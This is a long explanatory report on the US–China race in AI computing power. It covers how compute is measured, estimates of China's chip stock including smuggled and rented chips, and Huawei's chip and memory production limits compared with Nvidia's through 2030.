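# Whether the United States can keep its lead in AI while China builds faster

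## The two arguments and the terms they use

Companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI models, and both governments see AI as a contest. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power and, together with its allies, makes the best chips. China generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *China’s electricity advantage in the AI race*) and builds power plants and other large infrastructure much faster. Some observers expect the American lead to last because China is short of chips, while others expect Chinese construction to gradually reduce it. Who is right depends on how chips, buildings, electricity, money and permission combine.

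### How a chip becomes usable compute

*Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, mainly those of Nvidia, a California company whose H100 chip, released in 2022, is still the common standard for comparison. To work, the chips need fast memory beside the processor, cables and switches that connect thousands of them, a building that can carry away the heat, and a constant supply of electricity.

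A data centre's electricity needs are easy to underestimate. In *Elon Musk*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk, whose company xAI runs such data centres, estimated that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need about a gigawatt of generating capacity, or about 3 kilowatts a chip. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. His estimate includes networking gear and storage, an extra 40 percent for cooling on the hottest day in Memphis, and a further 20 to 25 percent so that generators can go offline for servicing. Without the cooling and the reserve, a little under 0.6 gigawatts remains. This is the *IT power*, the electricity that the computing equipment draws. The generating capacity a site needs can therefore be about 1.7 times its IT power, and either figure may be given as the site's power.

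Most of the money goes on chips. Patel put energy at only 10 to 15 percent of the total cost of owning a data centre. A developer can therefore afford expensive electricity, but a project stops if there is no electricity when the chips arrive.

Nearly all of this requires permission first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes three construction projects in *Build AI in America* (2025): the data centre, the power plant and the transmission line between them. In the United States, each may need land-use and environmental permits from federal, state and local authorities, and state utility commissions must also approve the transmission lines. Power plants and large users then wait in an *interconnection queue* to be connected to the grid. Developers can shorten the wait by generating *behind-the-meter power* at the data centre, though states generally require a separate approval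 for that too. The *time to power* is the time from a project's approval to when its first chips are running.

The kind of site needed depends on whether it will be used for training or inference. Training means developing a model by feeding it vast amounts of data. The largest training runs take place mainly inside single data centres, where engineers can link the chips tightly. In mid-2025 Anthropic expected one such run to need a 2-gigawatt data centre in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. Inference means running a finished model for its users. Each request takes little computing power, but the total grows with the number of users, and many smaller sites near the customers can share the load. Training also involves inference, because developers now train models partly on text that models generate. Musk told Patel that inference already makes up most of training.

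### Three ways to be ahead

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into *H100-equivalents* (H100e), which count each chip by its rated speed relative to the H100. A country's *stock* is all the compute it has, and its *flow* is the compute it adds in a year. A lead in model ability is separate from both, and people usually measure it as the number of months between an American model reaching some level and a Chinese model matching it.

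Each measure has a weakness. Rated speed can overstate a chip's performance. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that the Ascend 910C, made by the Chinese company Huawei, comes close to the H100 on paper, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it performed only 60 percent as well. The size of a country's chip stock depends on whether the count includes chips its companies use abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asia. A count of the chips located in China would miss these.

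Months are the vaguest measure of the American lead, and a tenfold lead in compute has no fixed equivalent in months. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the lead in models at about six months in December 2025, and Anthropic put it at "at least several months" in May 2026. Both figures look small next to the gap in compute. Anthropic attributes Chinese labs' ability to stay this close with less compute to Chinese talent, to chips the labs smuggle in or rent abroad, and to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one.

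### The smallest-input rule

ARI's *The Weakest Link*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes AI systems as "only as strong as their weakest input". For the yearly flow of compute one can write the idea as a formula:

F = min(C, P, B, K)

Here C is the compute in the chips that a country can make or buy in a year, P is the compute that its new power supply can run, B is the compute that its new buildings can house, and K is the compute that its investors can pay for. All four are measured in H100e a year. The smallest is the *binding constraint*, and raising any of the others adds no compute. Permission has no separate variable because it affects P and B. For example, a power plant without a permit adds nothing to P.

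Take two invented countries, with figures in millions of H100e a year.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (C) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Power (P) | 3 | 10 |
| Buildings (B) | 4 | 6 |
| Capital (K) | 6 | 5 |
| **Flow (F)** | **3** | **0.5** |

Country B would still add only half a million chips a year if it doubled its power supply, and Country A would still add only 3 million if it doubled its chip supply. If B's chip supply rises to 5 million a year, its flow also rises to 5 million and immediately passes A's, but its stock takes longer to catch up. If A started with 10 million chips and B with 1 million, and no chips wear out, B draws level after four and a half years. If A meanwhile raises its power supply from enough for 3 million new chips a year to enough for 4 million, B needs nine years, so a modest increase in the input that limits the leader can delay the follower by years.

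Huang argues that one input can substitute for another. "When you have an abundance of energy, it makes up for chips," he told Patel in April 2026. Chinese factories make an older class of chip, known as 7-nanometre, which does less work per watt. Huang says this doesn't matter to a country with plenty of power, because it can link together four or ten times as many chips.

Huang is right that cheap power makes weak chips worth running. But C is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, and electricity changes neither. Ten weak chips can replace one strong chip only if someone makes all ten. When Patel pressed him on this, Huang answered that Huawei had shipped "millions", which can be checked against estimates of chip production. The rule still holds, at least for a single year. It holds less strictly over several years, because a shortage gives companies a reason to find a way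 around it.

### The chip argument: the American lead will last

1. Chips are the scarcest input to AI.
2. China can neither make nor buy enough advanced chips.
3. The United States can power, house and permit the chips that its own companies buy.
4. An early lead compounds, because more compute yields better algorithms and better models, which help to build the next ones.
5. So the United States will stay ahead.

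The case for China's shortage rests on *export controls*, the US and allied rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest circuits, but the controls bar their sale to China, so Chinese factories rely on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. China also makes only small quantities of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. China's access to foreign technology depends on decisions in Washington, and in December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, a stronger chip than any it had previously let Nvidia sell there.

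The claim about American electricity supply is less certain than confident versions of the argument suggest. Anthropic, one of the argument's main proponents, wrote in 2025 that the country was not on track to meet AI's energy needs by 2028. It rejected the view that the United States cannot build, and listed ways the executive branch could speed up approvals without new authority from Congress. Even in Anthropic's account, the claim depends on reforms.

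### The construction argument: China will build its way past

1. China will close the gap in chips, or will work around it by using more chips of an older kind.
2. Once chips are no longer scarce, electricity and building speed decide who adds the most compute.
3. Chinese state direction supplies both.
4. American rules prevent a response in time.
5. So China will overtake the United States.

An early version of this argument appears in *The U.S. leads on chips, but China has an underrated advantage* (Shao, 2024). Shao, a consultant to technology companies, listed local legislation, regulations and community hearings as American "veto points", and contrasted them with a Chinese system that can quickly move money and energy into a favoured industry. She wrote that China could catch up fast "if and when" it learned to make powerful chips. Under the formula, until China can make those chips,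 extra power stations will help its AI only as much as they helped Country B.

Export controls might themselves help China meet that condition. ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank, argues that they have sped up China's drive to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls began. These claims can both be true, since the controls could have sped up existing programmes. Resolving the dispute depends on how many good chips those programmes produce.

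*State direction* means that the government steers sites, capital, electricity and purchasing through plans, state-owned firms and orders to officials. According to Anthropic, a Chinese construction permit typically takes three to six months, while some American reviews take years. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to Chinese regulators having the incentive and authority to speed up priority projects.

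The premise about American rules conflates regulatory capacity with the rule of law. *Regulatory capacity* is a government's ability to reach sound, lasting decisions on permits quickly. It differs from the amount of regulation, since a country with strict standards can still decide quickly. The *rule of law* means that known rules bind the government too, and that independent courts enforce them. If weak capacity causes the American delays, the United States could build faster and keep its independent courts. It would have to give up some of the rule of law to build faster only if the rule of law itself causes the delays. Anthropic says the United States should not adopt China's approach to permits.

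The two arguments also concern different time frames. Anthropic is concerned with 2028, while the construction argument usually has no date. Patel conceded to Huang that China might eventually "out-manufacture everybody" but insisted that the next few years matter. Both sides could have the facts right if the United States is well ahead in 2028 and behind in 2040.

### Who holds them, and what they stand to gain

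Anthropic and CFR are leading proponents of the chip argument. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so rules that keep those labs short of chips help its business as well as the national interest it appeals to. Huang complained to Patel that the policy was "all for the benefit of one company". CFR sells neither chips nor models, but it also argues for keeping the controls. It concedes a great deal to the other side, holding that the American edge rests on compute alone and that China equals or surpasses the United States in everything else, including electricity.

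The people who stress speed and power are a more mixed group. Huang wants permission to sell in China, where Nvidia once had a large share of the market. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warned the White House of an "electron gap" in a letter by its policy chief, Lehane (2025). The letter also asked for faster permits, wider tax credits and government loans at a time when the company was developing six large data centre sites. Musk says that data centres on the ground will run out of power, and his company SpaceX plans to put them in orbit. Anthropic reports that the main voices in China calling export controls futile are officials and state media, who are probably trying to sway American policymakers, while executives at Chinese AI labs complain that they lack chips. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, but the executives' complaints carry some weight because they contradict their own government's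 position.

Few of the Americans in this group predict defeat. Lehane said the United States leads the world in AI and urged it to build 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year to keep that lead. In CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), Huang said that a data centre takes three years to build in the United States, while China can "build a hospital in a weekend", but also that the United States is generations ahead in chips. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told a Senate committee that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

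Musk comes closest to forecasting that China will win. He expects China to "far exceed the rest of the world" in AI compute and, as investingLive reported in January 2026, assumes it will solve the chip shortage.

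## How large the US lead in computing power is

The chip argument and Musk's forecast are both based on the fact that China has much less compute than the United States today. Recent estimates of the American advantage range from about six to one to about sixteen to one, and much of the difference comes from what each estimate counts.

### Where chips sit, who owns them and who uses them

If an American cloud company puts 100,000 Nvidia chips in a data centre in Malaysia and rents them all to ByteDance, the chips are Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. American labs rent chips too, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a dataset from a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs. But they rent mainly from other American companies, so the choice of definition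 affects the American total less than the Chinese one.

The newest estimate measures AI compute by location, using a database of chip imports that Epoch AI launched in October 2026. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a lead of roughly seven to one. Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records show where the chips go when they leave. China's share also includes the chips it makes itself, which Epoch adds separately.

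The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, drawing on the same work, that China's share is about 18 percent by number of chips. If those chips supply 10 percent of the compute, the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

One weakness of customs records is that two countries can describe the same shipment differently. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it is being sent. A server that travels from Taiwan through Malaysia to China is therefore an import from Taiwan in China's records and an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Dylan Patel and Sherman, 2026), a newsletter from the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. The customs category also includes ordinary servers,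 so AI chips can't account for the whole discrepancy. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found a similar but smaller mismatch for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. Estimates of China's compute will therefore be lower if they rely on exporters' records than if they rely on China's.

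Counting by owner makes the gap look wider. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies at just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 25 percent. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent, about thirteen times the share of all Chinese companies combined. The estimate of Chinese companies' Nvidia chips is based on Nvidia's reported revenue from China and from the models it designed for that market. It leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The data also cover only five chip designers, of which only Huawei is Chinese.

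### Counting what Chinese companies can use

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026, tries to fill these gaps by adding up the chips Chinese companies get through every channel, including remote access.

| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
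| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** |

The estimate of legal purchases is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Nearly half of the computing power China bought legally comes from the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with export controls. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but each has 15 percent of an H100's rated speed, so together they equal 224,000 H100e. Most of the rest comes from A100s bought before the controls began in October 2022, and from the A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold for a year afterwards.

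Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the domestic channel. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller firms make up the rest, about 200,000 H100e. ChinaTalk reports being fairly confident about the number of chips in this channel but much less confident about how well they work.

ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate is unstable. Its central figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e because of a single news story that broke while ChinaTalk was working on it, about an alleged plot by executives of the American server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is higher, at 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025. Nanos and colleagues give a still higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. OpenAI ran about 1.7 million H100e on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and at that rate 1.5 gigawatts would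 be about 1.4 million H100e. Using this figure instead of ChinaTalk's would raise the Chinese total to about 3.7 million H100e, still within the published range.

Rented compute is the largest channel and the least certain. ChinaTalk estimated it by starting with known and reported clusters, chiefly one in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle, and then applying a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* separately estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, with the true figure probably near the low end if press reports are accurate. The American cloud companies could resolve much of the uncertainty, but none of the four largest would tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves Chinese firms.

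ChinaTalk's total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100e that Epoch estimated the world had at the time. Even if American companies could use every other chip, their lead would be only about six to one, the smallest of the recent estimates.

The channels also show why Epoch's two figures differ. Legal purchases plus Huawei's chips come to 1.16 million H100e. *Weekly* (2026), a newsletter on the chip industry, gives the same number as Epoch's estimate of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Adding smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese chipmakers brings the total inside China to 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the world's stock. That is close to the 10 percent in Epoch's customs count, partly because ChinaTalk took its legal-purchase and Huawei numbers from Epoch's data.

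ChinaTalk's published range runs roughly from the sum of the four estimates' low ends to the sum of their high ends. The true total would reach either extreme only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction, so if their errors are independent, the range is wider than it needs to be.

### The check from the demand side

A day later ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, who worked without seeing the first result. Corvino asked how many chips China's AI services need. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other inference would keep about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Since working inference chips are busy only about 55 percent of the time, that requires 431,000. For training, Corvino scaled up from the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and arrived at a dedicated pool of 128,000. The last step allows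 for chips in transit, in reserve or not yet set up, by assuming that only 20 percent of the whole fleet is in use:

(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The close match with the supply-side count is weak evidence, because the 20 percent comes from conversations and common opinion. Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which gives a total of 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent.

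The formula also seems to count idleness twice. Corvino defines the 20 percent as the share of all Chinese chips in use at a given moment, but the figure the formula divides by 20 percent already includes idle inference chips and a training pool that is unused for eight months of the year. Averaged over the year, training occupies only about 34,000 H100e. Adding the inference chips in use brings the total to 271,000 busy at any moment. Dividing that by 20 percent gives 1.4 million, half the published total of 2.8 million. The published total would be right only if about 10 percent of the chips were busy, which is the bottom of Corvino's range.

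In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gave a higher estimate of the compute available to China, 4.6 million H100e, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Like ChinaTalk, the institute put rented compute at about 1 million, so the whole difference is in chips inside China, 3.6 million in its count and 1.8 million in ChinaTalk's. Some of that difference must be growth since ChinaTalk's count, which mostly covers chips up to the end of 2025. The institute also gives the widest ratio, an American lead of about sixteen to one, but only for training compute.

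### China's official total

According to a speech on the website of the Chinese government's National Data Administration, which a reader cited beneath ChinaTalk's supply-side article, China had 1,590,000 petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. The figure as cited doesn't specify the precision of the numbers used in the calculations, and a chip's speed depends on that precision. An H100 manages roughly 2 petaflops with 8-bit numbers, 1 with 16-bit numbers and 0.067 with ordinary 32-bit numbers, so the official total could mean 800,000, 1.6 million or 24 million H100e.

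The last of these exceeds Epoch's estimate for the whole world. The first is less than the legal purchases and Huawei chips alone. The 16-bit reading fits best, and would put the official figure close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. But this reading is inferred only from the fit, and officials may include old chips or leave out smuggled ones.

Older targets add to the confusion. China aimed for 300 exaflops (300,000 petaflops) of computing capacity of all kinds in 2025, and Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025) says this was measured at 32-bit precision. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP, puts that year's goal for AI compute at 105 exaflops. The reported total is fifteen times the AI goal. China may have far exceeded it, but a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit figures could produce the same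 jump, because an H100 is about fifteen times faster with 16-bit numbers.

Lists of known data centres can't establish how large the US lead in computing power is. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) used one such list and treated its Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure.

### What rated speed leaves out

Even a perfect count in H100e would understate China's ability to serve its users, because H100e measures only how fast chips calculate. During inference, when a model answers a user, the chip often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The H20 has a slow processor but unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than an H100 for inference. Counting each H20 as one H100 for inference would raise China's total by almost 1.3 million, to about 4.1 million.

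But the same correction also helps the American side. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a new index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. On this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated compute grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips presumably account for most of the difference, and American companies buy most of those chips.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and badly documented, so developers get less out of them than out of US chips with the same rated speed. How much less is uncertain. If the Ascend 910C delivers 60 percent of an H100's performance, as DeepSeek's researchers found, instead of the 77 percent that ChinaTalk assumes, China's total falls by only about 110,000 H100 equivalents.

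The effect on training is larger than that suggests. At a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, Chinese practitioners described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) concluded from such conversations that training the most advanced models still relies largely on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which Chinese labs reach through partners abroad. The practitioners' accounts suggest that rented chips can be used for large training runs despite the distance, contrary to what ChinaTalk had supposed. This is a strong reason to include rented compute in China's total.

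Epoch's ownership figures include some chips that are not yet running, because they count a chip when its seller books the revenue, which may be months before anyone switches it on. The faster the stock grows, the larger the share that is not yet running. If American compute grows 2.6 times a year and chips take four months to start running, that share is about a quarter. Delays in power or construction would increase it, but the increase would not show up in a count of sales.

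### Whether the gap is widening

The newest data suggest that the US lead is growing, at least in relative terms. The United States received 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026, 何 reported, compared with 72 percent of that added since 2022. A country's share of total compute rises when its share of new compute is larger than its share of the existing total. Chinese companies' holdings grew almost fivefold in 2024 and 2025, from 244,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) to 1.16 million, but their share of the world total still fell. In the third quarter of 2026, the American company Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs alone, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the AI compute inside China at the start of the year.

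China's domestic chip production is unlikely to reverse the decline in its share soon, since Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Institute for Progress expects China's total to reach 8.8 million H100 equivalents in 2027, nearly double the 2026 figure. But new capacity worldwide has been growing about 2.5 times a year, and at that pace China's share would keep shrinking.

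A larger American share doesn't prove that China's share is smaller, because third countries hold nearly a fifth of the compute added since 2022, and Chinese companies use some of it. Ownership figures also omit channels such as smuggling and renting, which have been growing. ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, and the Institute for Progress expected rented compute to rise from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. Policy may change that forecast. In November 2026 the US government moved against both smuggled and rented chips, as Parekh (2026) described in the newsletter *AI*. Those two channels make up just over half of ChinaTalk's total.

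### Single sites, and why gigawatts mislead

National totals may be the wrong comparison. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 14.3 million American AI chips and 4.6 million Chinese ones, but argues that what matters is whether China can gather enough chips for one lab to match the Americans. In the paper's assessment, China has enough for a training run of about 100,000 chips, the scale of the leading American runs.

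That may be right for a single run, but China trails by at least as much in concentrated compute as in total compute. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, around 60 percent of ChinaTalk's total for all Chinese companies. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in China. It estimates the site's power from satellite images of cooling equipment and its chips from Huawei's sales, arriving at 81,000 H100e, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest site, has about fourteen times as much.

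Forecasts for 2030 are usually given in gigawatts. *In US-China AI data center race* (2026), from the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES, forecasts 118 gigawatts of American data centre capacity that year and expects the United States to keep a substantial lead over China. Comparing gigawatts understates that lead because Chinese chips do less computing per unit of power. Horinger's 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) need 170 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or about 480 H100e per megawatt. OpenAI's fleet had about 920 per megawatt at the end of 2025. If China had 60 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2030 and the United States had 118, the American lead would be about two to one in power but, at these two rates, nearly four to one in compute.

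The difference in compute per watt may grow. Epoch expects Horinger's power to double by early 2028 but its compute to rise by only three quarters, while each new generation of Nvidia chips does more per watt. Data centre capacity in gigawatts also includes buildings without AI chips. Cottier and Bye left out one zone of the Horinger campus because its buildings, though they look almost identical to the others, have too little cooling for AI servers.

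## Chip production: why fast building has not closed the gap

China's fast construction adds to two inputs in the formula, power and buildings, but its AI industry is short of chips. China is expanding its chip factories, but fast construction helps mainly with the buildings, and most of the difficulty lies in the machines inside them.

### From wafer to working chip

An AI chip combines *logic dies*, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply the data. Factories make many dies at once on a *wafer*, a round slice of silicon. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the wafer, then other machines etch the pattern and deposit new material. These steps repeat for each layer. Finer patterns fit more transistors, the switches that perform these calculations, onto each die.

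TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, prints the finest layers with EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has only DUV machines. To print details too fine for one DUV exposure, it exposes the same layer several times with different patterns. This *multipatterning* takes more machine time and adds chances for error. It is far more expensive and less efficient than EUV, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. It also produces less dense chips. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin generation, fits 224 million.

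Some dies on every wafer are faulty, and the share that work is the *yield*. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per unit of area, the chance that a die of area A has none is:

Y = e^(−D × A)

Defects therefore reduce yield most for large dies. Epoch gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre die, close to the largest size possible, would have a yield of 12 percent.

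The formula probably explains why Huawei chose smaller dies for its newer AI chips. Its best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. At the phone chip's defect rate, the smaller size would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 percent. SMIC's actual yields are uncertain, but in 2025 Epoch AI cited reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre dies worked, compared with 90 percent of TSMC's.

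Memory makers build HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and wiring them together vertically. In *packaging*, the last step of chip production, a company mounts the logic dies and memory stacks on a silicon base with very fine wiring. A failure at this step can waste all the good parts in the package. Epoch assumes that a fifth of Huawei's packages failed in 2024 and 2025.

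Building a factory faster does not shorten the other delays in chip production. A new factory cannot make chips until its machines arrive, and SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November 2026 that some equipment orders take more than 24 months to deliver (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). Engineers must then adjust the whole sequence of production steps until enough dies work. Even in a running factory, Epoch allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip that uses it.

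The smallest-input rule applies within chip production too: output depends on whichever is scarcest of logic dies, memory stacks and packaging capacity.

### Fewer chips, and weaker ones

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips, so Epoch compares it with Nvidia. The table shows Epoch's median estimates for 2026, with the speed per chip worked out from the totals.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
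|---|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| **Total H100e** | **880,000** | **23 million** | **26 times** |

Nvidia produces about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is almost seven times as fast, so the total computing power of Huawei's chips is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6 percent. If Huawei produced as many chips as Nvidia without improving them, it would reach 15 percent.

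Huawei is catching up with Nvidia in the number of chips it makes. It produced about 800,000 in 2025, when Nvidia sold 4.5 million, and 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's advantage in numbers fell from nearly six to one in 2025 to four to one in 2026. Huang's claim that Huawei had shipped "millions" is roughly right as a count, since it produced 2.3 million over the two years. But Huawei's 2026 chips have the combined rated speed of only 880,000 H100s.

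Each company accounts for only part of its country's chip output. Cambricon, Alibaba and other designers add to China's total, but Google's chips add far more to the American total.

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on memory speed per dollar than on calculations per dollar. Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, and about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. By these figures, a Chinese company that mainly runs finished models may get reasonable value from Huawei, though it still has to find enough chips to buy.

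### Why memory is scarce

Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use Chinese HBM. Another 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied in 2025, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. The remaining 750,000 don't use HBM.

These are the Ascend 950PR, a version of the 950 built around slower memory that Chinese factories make in quantity. Huawei designed it for *prefill*, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's request. Prefill takes a lot of calculation but relatively little data from memory. Writing the answer requires much more data, so Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which does that job. This split helps Huawei work around the HBM shortage, but it makes half of the company's chips less useful for other work.

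Chinese companies can't build another stockpile like the about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM they bought before American controls took effect. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its remaining share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on two Chinese makers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Epoch uses, expects CXMT to increase the wafers it starts for HBM each month from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

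*Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that CXMT's third-quarter revenue rose 613 percent in a year to 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion). The company's chief executive, Cao Kanyu, credited both higher production and higher prices during a memory shortage, so output grew less than revenue. HBM accounts for less than a tenth of CXMT's wafers in 2026.

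Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028, but this would help Huawei less than one might expect. The compute Huawei can produce from Chinese HBM depends on how much memory it has and how much compute it pairs with each gigabyte. Epoch breaks down Nvidia's advantage into the same two factors.

| Nvidia's advantage, if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
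| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| **Compute produced** | **about 200 times** | **about 100 times** |

The 2026 ratio is far higher than 26 because it excludes chips that use foreign HBM or no HBM. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in memory shrinks to less than a sixth of its 2026 size, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte more than triples as it moves to faster chips. An extra gigabyte of memory would then give Huawei a ninth as much compute as it would give Nvidia. The main limit would be starting to shift from memory supply to the performance of each chip, though memory would still account for slightly more of the gap.

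Huawei could respond to the memory shortage by putting more logic beside each gigabyte, but it would need more dies from SMIC, whose best production lines are already in demand. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes those lines as a more immediate constraint than Chinese companies' ability to design chips. SMIC as a whole used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). If China solved the memory shortage, it might therefore soon run short of logic. Epoch's forecasts assume that memory is the tightest limit through 2028, and Epoch treats them as upper bounds on domestic output if logic or packaging runs short first.

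### Forecasts to 2030

| Scenario for Huawei | H100e produced that year | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | less than 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, with ten times that much HBM smuggled in | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, optimistic expansion of Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

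For its 2028 forecast, Epoch assumes that CXMT meets its expansion targets, that Huawei gets 65 percent of CXMT's HBM, and that Nvidia gets 44 percent of the world's. Huawei's share could be smaller if Chinese rivals outbid it. Epoch includes the smuggling scenario to show that even an implausible amount of smuggling, worth more than $40 billion, would leave a large gap. Epoch leaves out chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, because Huawei plans no more of them through 2029. If Huawei changed those plans, it could make more chips than Epoch forecasts for 2028.

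The 2030 estimate is much rougher. It assumes that Chinese factories start 2 million DRAM wafers a month, compared with a published estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30 percent of them for HBM. It also assumes that Huawei keeps doubling the speed of its chips with each generation. This scenario is the best support for the construction argument, since Huawei's output would grow more than tenfold in two years. But Huawei would still produce less in 2030 than Nvidia does in 2026. The comparison holds Nvidia's production at its 2028 level, so the real gap in 2030 would probably be wider.

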